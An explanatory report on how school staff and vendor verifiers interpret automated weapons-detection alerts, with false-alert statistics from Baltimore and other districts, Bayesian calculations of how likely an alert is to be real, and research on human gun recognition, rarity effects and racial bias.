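# Can school security staff correctly interpret and act on automated weapons alerts?

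## What the alerts are and who has to answer them

Automated weapons detection products scan for guns and other weapons and send a person a message, called an alert, when they may have found one. Schools in the United States are the main users. Two kinds of product send these alerts. Camera-based gun detection software analyses security-camera video for visible firearms, and walk-through scanners at entrances flag people or bags that may carry a concealed weapon. Neither can disarm anyone, so someone has to judge the alert, decide what to do, tell others and act, usually within minutes. In nearly all cases, there is no weapon. How well school staff respond is a separate question from how well the detectors work, because staff can mishandle an alert even from a good detector.

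### The two kinds of system

Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI are the main suppliers of camera-based gun detection, and their software runs on cameras the school already owns. *Bridging the gap between criminology and computer vision* (Houser, McMillan and Dong, 2024) describes one widely available detector of this type, which divides an image into a grid, draws a box around any patch that resembles a gun, and gives that classification a confidence score. Omnilert sends detections above a set threshold to a human reviewer, according to Matthews's Newsweek article *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

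The software can detect a gun only if it is in plain view. ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions* exclude concealed and holstered weapons and give a rule of thumb that the object must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, in adequate light. In a 1920-by-1080 image, that is about 2,070 pixels, or a square about 45 pixels on a side, so the object a person then has to identify can be very small. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fatally shot a classmate while Omnilert's software was running. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the company said the software missed the pistol because he did not brandish it in view of any camera running the detection. In *School Metal Detectors and Weapons Detection Systems*, the school-security consultant Kenneth Trump cites local television reporting that the software activated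 later, when armed police entered the building.

Walk-through scanners are meant to find weapons that cameras cannot show. Evolv makes them, and its *Beginners Guide to Weapons Detection* also lists Athena Security, SoundThinking, Xonar and XtractOne as makers. People walk between two upright sensors. According to Undark, the Evolv Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to examine what they are carrying, and its software sorts the objects by material, size and shape, so that a pistol should stand out from keys or a phone. Schools can choose the sensitivity on some models. Trump explains that a higher setting may find more small blades but may also flag more laptops, water bottles and binders, while a lower one keeps the queue moving but may let some weapons through. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners and, police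 say, later attacked a classmate with it.

Estimates of how common these systems are vary widely. In a nationally representative survey that Education Week (2026) published in May, 25% of respondents said their districts or schools used AI camera monitoring to detect threats or fights, and 21% said they used passive screening systems that identify weapons without metal detectors. The first figure includes software that detects fights, so the share with camera-based gun detection is probably lower. Trump quotes much lower federal figures for metal detectors. In 2021–22, about 2% of public schools used them to check students daily, and about 6% did so at random. The two surveys covered different equipment, several years apart, and Education Week's respondents could answer yes for a whole district.

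The companies publish their own counts of how widely their systems are used. Omnilert reports more than 600 schools in 50 districts. Evolv reports that its scanners screen 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings, or at most about 570 people per building. Igbonoba (2025), in *AI in School Security*, reports that VOLT had school and university customers in 12 states by August 2025. ZeroEyes (2026) claims "thousands of locations", but that total includes military and business customers and sites abroad.

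### One alert of each kind

When camera software flags an object in a student's hand, the first person to see the alert is usually a verifier, who judges whether it shows a weapon. The material verifiers see varies by company. ZeroEyes sends the images to staff who have no live feed; a spokesperson told Undark that their screens stay blank until the software flags a gun. VOLT's reviewers watch a few seconds before and after the flagged moment. An undated press release from Omnilert describes still images and a short video clip.

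The object alone often doesn't show whether an alert is a real threat. Omnilert's *The Promise and Limits of AI in Security* tells the verifier to ask whether the person is in uniform, whether this is a rehearsal with props, and whether people nearby look frightened. A single frame may not show any of this. The guide gives the verifier four options: escalate at once, cancel the alert, keep watching through other cameras, or contact someone on site who may know the person. Escalating means treating the alert as real by calling police, locking down the school, or both, and cancelling means recording that it needs no response.

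ZeroEyes advertises that it sends alerts in three to five seconds, and Omnilert claims in a press release that its staff can verify one in as little as three. But according to Omnilert's guide, analysts review clips of five to ten seconds, which take longer than three seconds to watch. The fastest times presumably come from cases where a single image was enough.

ZeroEyes says that if its verifier judges the gun to be real, the alert goes to the phones and desktops of local staff, local police and the school resource officer (a sworn police officer assigned to a school). Its analysts also work down a contact list by phone. The alert describes the person and gives the type of gun and the last known location. The company tells customers that they can trust such an alert to be "a real threat that requires a response", so on its account the people in the school have nothing left to judge and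 only need to act.

A scanner alert reaches someone standing a few feet from the student. A photograph in Igbonoba's article shows an Evolv demonstration in which an orange box on a screen marks a person's hip. The box shows where to look but doesn't identify the object. The staff member then does a secondary search, checking the person or bag, perhaps with a handheld metal detector, to find what caused the alert. At a busy entrance, staff have to do this correctly while other students wait in line. The routine is standard with older metal detectors, but several researchers told Undark that protocols are often absent for newer technologies, including cameras. Trump wants schools to decide in advance who orders a search, who performs it, what happens if the student refuses and when to involve the police.

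### Who checks the camera alerts

Schools can have alerts checked in three ways. In the first, the vendor checks them from its own centre. ZeroEyes staffs its operations centre around the clock with US military and police veterans. VOLT employs reviewers around the world, who decide whether to alert school officials or local authorities. CENTEGIX (2026), a panic-button company whose product connects to VOLT's, says that a person verifies every VOLT alert before it reaches a school's security team. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the material they publish includes no outside confirmation.

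A district security office can check the alerts instead. Baltimore County in Maryland has had Omnilert's software in all 165 of its schools, on more than 7,000 cameras, since spring 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools says in its *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) that safety professionals in its Department of School Safety validate or cancel each alert. If they validate it, the department notifies the county police. Other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", so they have the picture but no decision to make about it. Matthews reports an earlier stage that the district's description omits, in which Omnilert's own monitoring staff review the alerts and pass on those they cannot rule out.

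The third possibility is that staff in the school building check alerts themselves. Much less is on record about this arrangement. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Igbonoba that school officials can monitor the alerts in place of the company's reviewers, which could mean a district office or a principal. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* mentions a security official in a district near Baltimore County who sends alerts to trained security staff rather than to building principals. This suggests that principals receive alerts in some places, but it doesn't show how often they make the decision.

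### Four tasks

Whoever receives the alert must take four steps to answer it correctly, and the right response at each step depends on what the object turns out to be.

| Task | If the object is harmless | If it is a weapon and a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Recognise the phone, instrument or prop | Recognise the weapon and that its carrier has no business with it |
| Decide | Cancel the alert, or end the search | Escalate |
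| Tell others | Make sure that everyone who got the alert knows it is over | Give police and staff the place, the time and a description |
| Act | Let the student go on with the day | Protect the people nearby and bring in the police |

A person checking an alert can act on a harmless object or dismiss a real weapon. The first mistake can, at worst, bring armed police to a child who has done nothing. A false alert is an alert raised when no weapon is present, and a miss is a weapon that the system or the person checking failed to identify. A false alert may do little damage if somebody cancels it promptly and the response stops. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County in October 2025, however, police handcuffed a student over a bag of chips after the district office had already cancelled the alert.

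Some objects do not fit the table. A school resource officer's pistol is a real gun, so an alert for it is not false, but the verifier should still cancel it. With a good replica, no weapon is present, but a verifier who sees only a picture may be right to escalate. The school district in Robinson, Texas, told Igbonoba of alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a color guard rifle. The same ambiguity affects the companies' success counts. ZeroEyes' website claims over 1,000 verified dispatches of "actual weapons", while its spokesperson told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". If these are the same thousand, some of the weapons were toys or replicas. Anyone scoring verifiers has to decide beforehand whether calling a replica a gun counts as an error.

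The base rate is the share of all the people or scenes examined in which a weapon is present. It is very low in schools, so staff get nearly all of their practice on harmless things. Compliance means acting as the system advises when it raises an alert, for instance by stopping the student with the flagged bag. Reliance means assuming that all is well when no alert comes. A guard can show high compliance and low reliance by searching every flagged bag carefully while still watching the students who walk through without an alert. At Antioch, the danger would have come from reliance, because the gun was out of the cameras' view.

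### What researchers have tested

Almost all public information about how these alerts are relayed comes from the companies that sell the systems, a few districts and reporters. As of early 2026, Undark could find no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well commercial AI weapons detection works, in schools or elsewhere. SecurityInfoWatch later judged, in an article that cites Education Week's May 2026 survey, that the technology had not yet been shown either to work or to fail. Trump, writing after an incident in October 2026, still calls independent research on school weapons screening limited, and the 2025 review he cites found only a few studies with weak methods.

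Undark cites a paper by Houser and colleagues, published in the peer-reviewed *Security Journal*, on the limits of visual detection. The paper discusses those limits but mostly argues in favour of the technology. The researchers trained a detector on more than 11,000 still images and tested it on a portion they had set aside. Of the objects it labelled as guns, 94.6% were guns, and it found 85.6% of the guns in the pictures, missing about one in seven. It did worse when the gun was partly hidden or far from the camera, or when the image was poor, and it sometimes labelled phones as guns. These results come from a laboratory test of software, and most of the training pictures contained a person or a gun, so nobody should expect 94.6% of the alerts in a school corridor to be real. No one in the study received an alert or had to answer one.

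The paper advises requiring a human operator to verify each detection, since a mistaken one could lead police to use force on someone harmless. It assumes that this operator is already watching live video, with too many screens to follow, and that the software serves as a "second pair of eyes". Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, told SecurityInfoWatch that schools do not have people sitting in a room looking at monitors. Where he is right, the alert goes to someone who was busy with something else and not watching the video.

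Houser and colleagues also propose showing people and algorithms the same video, some of it with guns and some without, and comparing their accuracy and speed. This test would be useful, but it would measure how well people spot a gun unaided, whereas school staff have to judge a picture that software has already marked as a gun.

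## How likely an alert is to mean a real weapon

Most weapons alerts in schools are false. Most would still be false even if the detectors were much better, because hardly anyone brings a weapon to school. The share of alerts caused by real weapons, called the positive predictive value, depends on how rare weapons are, how many of them the system detects, and how often it flags people or scenes with no weapon.

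School records give a rough idea of how rare weapons are in schools. OSPI (2026), the education department of Washington State, counted 81 handgun incidents in public schools in 2024–25, 917 incidents with a knife or dagger, and 1,867 weapons incidents of all kinds. Washington has about 1.1 million public school students. If each attends for 180 days, there was one handgun incident for every 2.4 million student days and one weapons incident of any kind for every 106,000. The true rates must be higher, since schools record only the weapons they find out about.

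### The calculation

Suppose 100,000 students walk through a scanner and ten carry a weapon. This base rate, one in 10,000, is about ten times Washington's recorded figure. The scanner detects nine of the weapons. It also flags 10% of the other 99,990 students because of their laptops and water bottles, producing 9,999 false alerts. Staff therefore get 10,008 alerts, of which nine are real. The share of alerts that are real, called the positive predictive value, is 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

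Catching more weapons would barely change the share of alerts that are real. A scanner that caught all ten would raise it to only 0.1%. Reducing false alerts would help much more. If the scanner flagged 1% of harmless students, about 0.9% of alerts would be real, and if it flagged 0.1%, about 8% would be. For half of all alerts to be real, it could flag only nine of the 99,990 harmless students, or about one in 11,000.

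The false-alert rate, which is the share of harmless students the scanner flags, is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. In the first example, the false-alert rate is 10%, but 99.9% of the alerts are false. So a company can truthfully advertise that 90% of students walk through without an alert, even though almost every alert the guard sees is false.

In general, let *p* be the base rate, *d* the share of weapons that the system detects, and *f* the false-alert rate. Then

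$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The top line counts the real alerts and the bottom line counts all of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in a handier form if we use odds:

$$\text{odds of a weapon after an alert} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

In the example, the odds before the alert are 1 to 9,999. The ratio *d*/*f* is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, so the odds after the alert are 9 to 9,999, or 1 to 1,111. The alert makes the odds nine times higher, but they were so low to begin with that a weapon is still very unlikely.

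In Houser and colleagues' laboratory test, 94.6% of the software's gun labels were correct. The odds form also shows that this share could be much lower in a school. If half the test pictures showed a gun, the odds started at 1 to 1, and the software's label multiplied them by about 17.5. If the same software examined school scenes and one in 10,000 contained a gun, the same multiplication would give odds of about 1 to 570, so fewer than 0.2% of its alerts would be real.

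An alert from a camera system in use is even less likely to mean a real weapon, because the software examines images rather than people. The Baltimore Banner reports that Baltimore County's schools have 9,500 cameras. If the software checked one frame a second from each camera over a seven-hour day, it would examine about 240 million frames. If it wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 10 million, it would send about 24 false alerts a day, or more than 4,000 in a school year.

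### Baltimore City's scanners

Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, tried Evolv scanners at six schools before it bought them. Baltimore Fishbowl reports that more than 73,000 scans produced more than 17,500 alerts, ten of which led to a weapon. That is about 0.06% of alerts, or one in 1,750. The district's communications director, André Riley, described it as 1%, but 1% would have been about 175 weapons.

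The scanners flagged about 24% of entries. Even if they detected every weapon, *d*/*f* would be 1/0.24, so an alert made the odds of a weapon at most about four times those for a random student in the line.

The city now has the scanners in 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, officials told a city council committee that the system processes 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% trigger alerts. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 per school, and staff must clear each one before classes start. Nearly all are for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. At that rate, there would be about 756,000 alerts in a 180-day school year. Officials said the scanners had found no weapon in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

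WCBM's account of the same hearing, *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school*, differs from CBS News's by attributing the 14,000 entries and the 30% to a pilot program, so the current rate may be different. It also reports officials as saying that the scanners detected no *guns* in the previous year, while CBS News reports them as saying no *weapons*. If WCBM's wording is accurate, staff may have found knives that these totals leave out.

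The later results are also hard to reconcile with the first pilot, which found ten weapons in 73,000 scans, or one in 7,300. At 14,000 entries a day, the same rate would produce about two weapons a day and about 345 over a full school year, yet officials reported none. Allison Perkins-Cohen, the district's chief of staff, said the system seemed to be acting as a deterrent. If she is right, the scanners' success has made each alert less likely to be real. But staff would also find nothing if the scanners missed weapons, as they missed the hunting knife in Utica, or if staff missed them in hurried searches. The six pilot schools may also have had more weapons than the rest, or the pilot may have counted items that officials later left out. The number of alerts can't show which explanation is correct.

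Other districts report far fewer alerts per student. In Prince William County, Virginia, 92% of students walked through without incident, according to WTOP's *Prince William schools officials* (2024), so the scanners stopped about 8%. The district's security director, Ron Crowe, said the national average clearance rate was in the mid-80s percent, which would mean alerts for about 15%. When Antioch High School in Nashville tried Evolv after a shooting there, 10% of students had to have a secondary search, and Nashville Scene reports that the searches found no threats.

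At Prince William's rate, each Baltimore City school would have about 41 alerts a morning instead of 156. The district could reach that rate without missing more weapons if students carried fewer laptops through the scanners or took them out first. If it lowered the scanners' sensitivity instead, *d* would probably fall along with *f*, and the positive predictive value could rise while more weapons got into the building.

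Scanner alerts sometimes lead to guns. Hoodline (2026) reports that Nashville's scanners had detected six since the district installed them, three in the current school year. These scanners are Evolv's walk-through machines, although SecurityInfoWatch describes them as similar to the camera system that failed at Antioch. WDRB reports that staff at Valley High School in Louisville, Kentucky, found a gun and a full magazine in September 2025 after a backpack set off the weapons detection system. Neither district's count comes with a total number of alerts, so these counts don't show how many harmless students staff stopped for each gun.

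Evolv's totals suggest that its scanners very rarely find weapons. The company's *Building Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide* claims more than 173 million "education visitors" screened in the first half of 2026 and more than 3,000 knives tagged in schools, or about one knife for every 58,000 visitors. The comparison is rough because the visitor total may include colleges. The comparison also leaves out guns, as well as knives that the scanners missed.

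### Adding a person who checks the picture

A verifier can remove most of the false alerts from a camera system before they reach the police. The rates in this example are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured them in schools. If five of every 1,000 camera alerts show real guns, and the verifier recognises 95% of guns and clears 98% of harmless images, then on average 4.75 of the five guns and about 20 of the 995 harmless images get through. About five of the roughly 25 alerts the verifier passes on are therefore real.

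This is a large improvement, from 0.5% real to 19%, but four in five of the alerts that get past the verifier are still false. The result depends heavily on small differences in how many harmless images the verifier clears:

| Harmless images cleared | False alerts passed on | Real guns passed on | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 19.9 | 4.75 | 19% |
| 99% | 10.0 | 4.75 | 32% |
| 99.5% | 5.0 | 4.75 | 49% |
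| 99.9% | 1.0 | 4.75 | 83% |

For every 1,000 false alerts, a verifier who clears 98% of them sends police to about 20 harmless scenes, while one who clears 99.9% sends police to one. Both verifiers would seem excellent to anyone watching them work for an afternoon.

The verifier recognises 95% of guns in every row, so the number passed on stays the same. Recognising all five guns in the first row would raise the share of passed-on alerts that are real only from 19% to 20%, so a district that judged its verifiers by that share would hardly notice the difference. But the difference matters a great deal for safety, because a verifier who recognises 95% of guns cancels the alert for one real gun in every 20. A verifier can also raise the share by cancelling every doubtful alert, and some of those will be for real guns.

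The same verifier will also produce different results in different schools. If only one of the 1,000 alerts showed a gun, the 98% verifier would pass on about 21 alerts, of which only one, or less than 5%, would be real. A company that reports a high share of real alerts from sites where armed people are common, such as military bases, has not shown that a school would get the same share.

### When both checks fail on the same picture

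These calculations assume that the verifier clears 98% of the harmless images that the software has flagged. That is harder than clearing 98% of ordinary scenes, because the harmless objects in flagged images, such as phones, umbrellas and snack bags, looked enough like guns to trigger an alert. If the picture is dark or blurred, or the object fills only a few dozen pixels, there may not be enough detail for a person to identify it either.

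Suppose that 40 of the 995 harmless images are of this kind, and the verifier wrongly passes on half of them but clears 99.9% of the other 955. About 21 false alerts get through, and the share of passed-on alerts that are real is 18% instead of 83%. Nearly all the false alerts come from the 40 hard images, so more practice on easy images would help this verifier very little.

A second verifier helps less than one might expect, for the same reason. If two people each recognised 95% of guns and cleared 98% of harmless images, and their mistakes were independent, 92% of the alerts that passed both would be real. But if the second person looks at the same 40 hard images and is also wrong about half of them, ten false alerts pass both checks and the real share is only 31%. In the odds formula, each independent check multiplies the odds by its own ratio, but a second check of the same poor picture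 raises the odds by less than its full ratio.

In the Kenwood alert, people and software made the same mistake. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image and verified it because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesperson said in an account on the website of FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch. The spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, according to The Baltimore Banner. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated the incident, instead pointed to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand. On either explanation, the features that misled the software could also mislead a person. The district's reviewers then cancelled the alert, so a second human check can catch a mistake that the first missed, even if it won't do so reliably.

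The two checks may be linked in another way, since Education Week (2025) reports that Omnilert continuously analyses its reviewers' decisions and uses them to refine the software. This should reduce false alerts when the reviewers are right, but if they consistently make the same error, the software could start making it too. The software and the reviewers would then agree more often without being more accurate.

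A check on an alert is more useful when it brings new information. A second camera angle may show the whole object, and a call to a coach may establish that the rifle belongs to the color guard. The secondary search at a scanner also adds information, because the scanner responds to metal and shape, while the security guard can open the bag and look. The guard is therefore unlikely to mistake a laptop for a gun, even if it set off the scanner.

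### What the published camera totals count

In Baltimore County, staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since the district bought the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required notifying the police. These figures come from the Inspector General's report, published in late 2025, as cited by The Baltimore Banner. They are good evidence that staff judged nearly all the alerts harmless. They also show that camera alerts are much rarer than scanner alerts. Even 9,000 alerts, spread over 165 schools and about 300 school days, would average one per school every five or six days.

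But the 1% counts alerts that staff validated, which can include harmless objects. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The 1% also leaves out real guns that needed no police response, such as a school resource officer's pistol, and any weapon that staff mistook for a phone. The share of alerts that show a real gun could therefore be above or below the published figure. If Omnilert's staff filter out some detections first, as Matthews reports, the software is less accurate than the district's total suggests.

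ZeroEyes' figures come from a later point in the process. A company executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that it had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients nationwide so far in 2026, and that more than 160 of them, or about 4%, led to police apprehensions. Other alerts may also have been correct, because someone carrying a gun lawfully may need no apprehension, and a person with an illegal one may leave before the police arrive. Some of the people apprehended may have been unarmed, since police may detain someone over a replica. The company says that an apprehension need not mean an arrest.

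It is also unclear what counts as an alert. A security team member at a Las Vegas private school that uses ZeroEyes told KTNV that the school had had no real activations but still hears about anything "somewhat suspicious". If the 4,000 alerts include such notices, most were never claims that someone had a gun. Otherwise, the low number of apprehensions is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance that customers can treat its alerts as real threats. ZeroEyes said in a January announcement that its count of about 1,000 confirmed guns goes back to 2023. The 4,000 alerts came in only part of one year, which suggests that the two totals measure different things, although growth may explain some of the gap. Both totals include sites other than schools.

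To calculate a positive predictive value, a district would need to record what each alert turned out to be, including alerts that staff cancelled. To estimate misses, it would also need to record weapons found in other ways. Districts usually publish other kinds of results. For example, Lee County in Florida gave its school board a three-year comparison of results from its OPENGATE scanners, from which Bradbury, in *School district*, reports an overall fall in offences. This doesn't show how many alerts were real, though it may be good news about weapons in the county's schools.

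Maryland may soon have better figures. The state is evaluating weapons detection in all 24 of its school systems, with a final report due by December 1, 2026, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). However, the law that ordered the evaluation keeps the collected information out of public records, so outsiders may not be able to check the alert counts behind the findings.

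## Checking a camera alert and deciding whether to call the police

A verifier who opens a camera alert has to judge how likely it is that the picture shows a gun, and then whether that likelihood is high enough to call the police. A verifier who thinks the object is probably a clarinet may still be right to escalate, if missing a real rifle would be bad enough. People often treat these as one judgement, so when a school locks down over a clarinet, most assume that somebody mistook it for a rifle.

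Research on how well people recognise guns comes from British camera control rooms, airport trainees and psychology laboratories. None of the studies described here tested people who check school alerts.

### From the picture to a decision

The verifier first opens the image and finds the object the software has marked, which probably takes a second or two. The mark saves searching the scene, but it also means the verifier sees the software's answer before judging the object, which is a source of automation bias. Enlarging a still picture doesn't help much, because an object that filled 45 by 45 pixels has no more detail when it fills the screen. A live camera with a zoom lens can add detail. *Can CCTV Reliably Detect Gun Crime?* (Darker, Gale and colleagues) describes a British camera operator who noticed a man carrying something gun-shaped in a tightly wrapped bin liner and zoomed in to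 confirm the suspicion.

Staff can next look at the person's hand and posture. The hand helps them judge the object's size, and the grip may show whether the person is holding a handle or a flat phone. Movement can also show weight. The same operator watched a group of boys in a park pass round what looked like a small machine gun, and they handled it so easily that it was probably a light plastic imitation. A single frame could not have shown how they handled it, but watching one of Omnilert's clips to the end takes five to ten seconds. Posture is weaker evidence than shape, because people also shoulder musical instruments.

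The setting can change the meaning of a clear picture. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that the students at Kenwood were waiting at picnic tables for a ride home after football practice. A stranger could not have known that from a single frame. One control-room manager told Darker and colleagues that an operator needs about 12 months to learn what is normal in each area. A reviewer covering hundreds of schools can't learn them all that way. The reviewer can look around the frame in a few seconds, but may need to make a phone call to find out about a play or a dress-up day, unless the school sent its calendar in advance.

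If the verifier is still unsure, they can check earlier footage or a neighbouring camera, which could take ten seconds or a minute, depending on how quickly they find the right camera. ZeroEyes' *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* (2026) describes maps that mark each camera's position, field of view and blind spots. The company offers these maps to police and other responders, but a verifier could also use them to choose a second camera. ZeroEyes' reviewers have no live feed. If that remains true after an alert, they can see only the images the software sent.

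A second camera also adds the risk that the verifier will follow the wrong student. In advice on reviewing CCTV footage, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) warn that people are poor at noticing when two recordings show different people, and that they overrate their ability to notice. A verifier might therefore clear an unarmed student in the second view without realizing that the first view showed a different student.

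The verifier then cancels the alert, escalates it or keeps checking. The most useful further check is often a call to someone at the school, but it may take half a minute or more, and nobody may answer. At Antioch High School, the student fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Undark. Calling before escalating would seriously delay the response in a case like that, but would do little harm if a student were carrying a prop to rehearsal.

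### How well people recognise guns on camera

Darker and colleagues visited four British control rooms between June 2005 and December 2006, where shifts of two to eight operators watched between 31 and 240 cameras. Only two of the eight operators they interviewed had ever spotted a gun crime themselves, and one of those two had spotted four of the five incidents.

In the park and in the shopping street, the operator had begun watching for some other reason, such as the boys' clothes or the man's unusual walk, and suspected a gun only when the gun or its outline appeared. The operator also spotted two boys with what looked like BB guns. So experienced operators were good at noticing a gun's shape, but at least some of the guns were probably not firearms. These interviews can't show how often operators miss a gun, because operators can't describe guns they didn't notice.

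To measure failures, researchers need footage in which they know who has a gun. Darker, Gale and Blechko (2008), in *CCTV as an automated sensor for firearms detection*, tested camera operators on footage with concealed and unconcealed guns. They concluded that operators can detect firearms but can watch only so much video. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well someone tells guns from other objects) from the criterion (how much evidence that person wants before answering "gun"). A simple score mixes the two. Of two verifiers with the same sensitivity, one may call the police whenever there is doubt while the other waits for a clear view.

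Blechko, Darker and Gale (2008), in *Skills in detecting gun carrying from CCTV*, found that how often observers judged someone to have a gun varied with how much carrying one affected that person's anxiety. But the person's anxiety was unrelated to how well observers could tell who had a gun. Observers who scored well on a test of reading body language were also no better at detecting a concealed gun.

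The same team's results are mixed. In *Exploring Essential Skills of CCTV Operators*, Blechko, Darker and Gale found that the emotional state gun carriers reported was related to how well observers could judge whether they were carrying. Even if that finding is right, it concerns concealed guns, while camera-based detection raises alerts for visible objects. A verifier should therefore give more weight to the object than to whether the person looks nervous.

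A fair test for verifiers would use harmless objects that resemble guns, since the software sends them images of such objects. Darker, Kuo and colleagues (2009) used staged footage of guns and matched harmless objects in *Automation of the CCTV-mediated detection of individuals illegally carrying firearms*, but they were testing algorithms, not verifiers.

### Why rare guns are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten had a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They missed more because they had got used to answering no, not because the pictures were harder.

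Haste may explain part of this. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let volunteers take back their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Many people had apparently pressed "no" out of habit and realised the mistake a moment later. In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that harder, luggage-like searches still produced many misses. A button to reopen a cancelled alert would therefore be worth having, but it would not help if the verifier never recognised the gun.

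Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, David Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, had 125 new American airport screeners examine five blocks of simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. At most 5% of bags contained a threat in the first three blocks, half did in the fourth, and threats were rare again in the fifth. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when they were common. They also did better in the last block than in the first three, after learning whether each answer was right in the fourth.

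These screeners are closer to school verifiers than student volunteers are, because they had trained for a security job and knew that their performance mattered. But an airport screener must search a whole bag and may stop too soon, while a verifier looks at an object that software has already marked. The marking should prevent some misses, but the verifier can still demand more evidence after repeated harmless alerts, and that shift in the criterion was much of the problem in the laboratory studies.

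A school verifier may see guns even less often than Wolfe's volunteers did. If one alert in 200 shows a real gun, as in the earlier illustration, someone who checks ten alerts a day will see a gun about once every four working weeks. Nobody has measured what share of guns such a person would miss, and the 30% from the laboratory should not be used as an estimate.

### Race and mistaken weapons

A person's race can affect what others think they see, especially when they have little time. In *Prejudice and Perception*, Keith Payne (2001) showed volunteers a Black or white face for a fifth of a second, then a handgun or a hand tool for another fifth, and asked which object it was. With no deadline, they identified guns faster after a Black face than after a white one. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

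Payne explained the errors with a simple model. Let *C* be the probability that a person manages to answer from the object itself, and let *A* be the probability of saying "gun" when that fails. The probability of calling a tool a gun is then

$$(1-C)\,A$$

The deadline lowered *C*, and the face influenced *A*. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 60% after a Black face and 50% after a white one. If *C* is 90%, people call 6% of tools guns after a Black face and 5% after a white one. If *C* falls to 50%, they call 30% and 25% of tools guns. The gap grows from one percentage point to five without anyone becoming more prejudiced. A blurred image might lower *C* as a deadline does. If so, a sharper picture and a few more seconds would reduce both the effect of race and the number of errors.

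Payne's task was very different from checking an alert because the face and the object appeared separately. *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, by Joshua Correll, Bernadette Park and colleagues (2002), used a somewhat closer task, a video game in which Black and white men appeared against realistic backgrounds with a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. Players had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". They were faster to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and faster to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was white. When players had less time, the man's race affected their errors instead of their speed. In a community sample, Black and white players showed similar levels of bias.

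Later studies support a small effect in the laboratory, but results for trained people are less consistent. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin (2015) combined 42 studies in *Is the evidence from racial bias shooting task studies a smoking gun?* Players were slightly quicker to shoot armed Black targets and needed less evidence to shoot Black targets in general. The average differences were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as small.

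Correll and colleagues (2007) found in *Across the Thin Blue Line* that police officers' response times showed racial bias, but that officers, unlike members of the public, did not set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets than white ones. In *The Reverse Racism Effect*, Lois James, Stephen James and Bryan Vila (2016) found the opposite of the usual bias. Officers in a more realistic simulator took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. These officers may have been more careful because they knew that researchers were watching. Both studies also tested decisions about whether to shoot, while a remote reviewer decides whether to send an alert.

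Students' youth may not protect them from racial bias. In *Does Seeing Faces of Young Black Boys Facilitate the Identification of Threatening Stimuli?* (2016), Andrew Todd, Kelsey Thiem and Rebecca Neel repeated the face-and-object experiment with the faces of five-year-old boys. Their white volunteers showed as much racial bias with these faces as with adult faces.

The absence of facial recognition doesn't rule out bias, because the human verifier still looks at a picture of a person. ZeroEyes told Undark that there is "no risk of bias based on skin color" because its platform does no facial recognition, but none of these experiments involved facial recognition either. A vendor could mask faces and skin on the verifier's first look, since they seldom help to identify the object. Or it could show its verifiers the same object in the same pose, held by students of different races, and publish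 the results.

### When the chance of a gun is high enough

Suppose the verifier has looked at the picture and thinks there is a probability *p* that it shows a real gun and a threat. Let *C_F* be the cost of a false escalation, and *C_M* the cost of missing a gun. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C_F*, because it does harm when there is no gun. Cancelling has an expected cost of *pC_M*. Escalating is the better choice when

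$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing a gun is 99 times as bad as a false escalation, a verifier should call the police whenever the chance of a gun is above 1%. A verifier who is 95% sure that the object is harmless should then call, because there is still a 5% chance that it is a gun. If a miss is only 9 times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%, and the same verifier should cancel the alert. Verifiers cannot determine which ratio is right by getting better at recognising guns.

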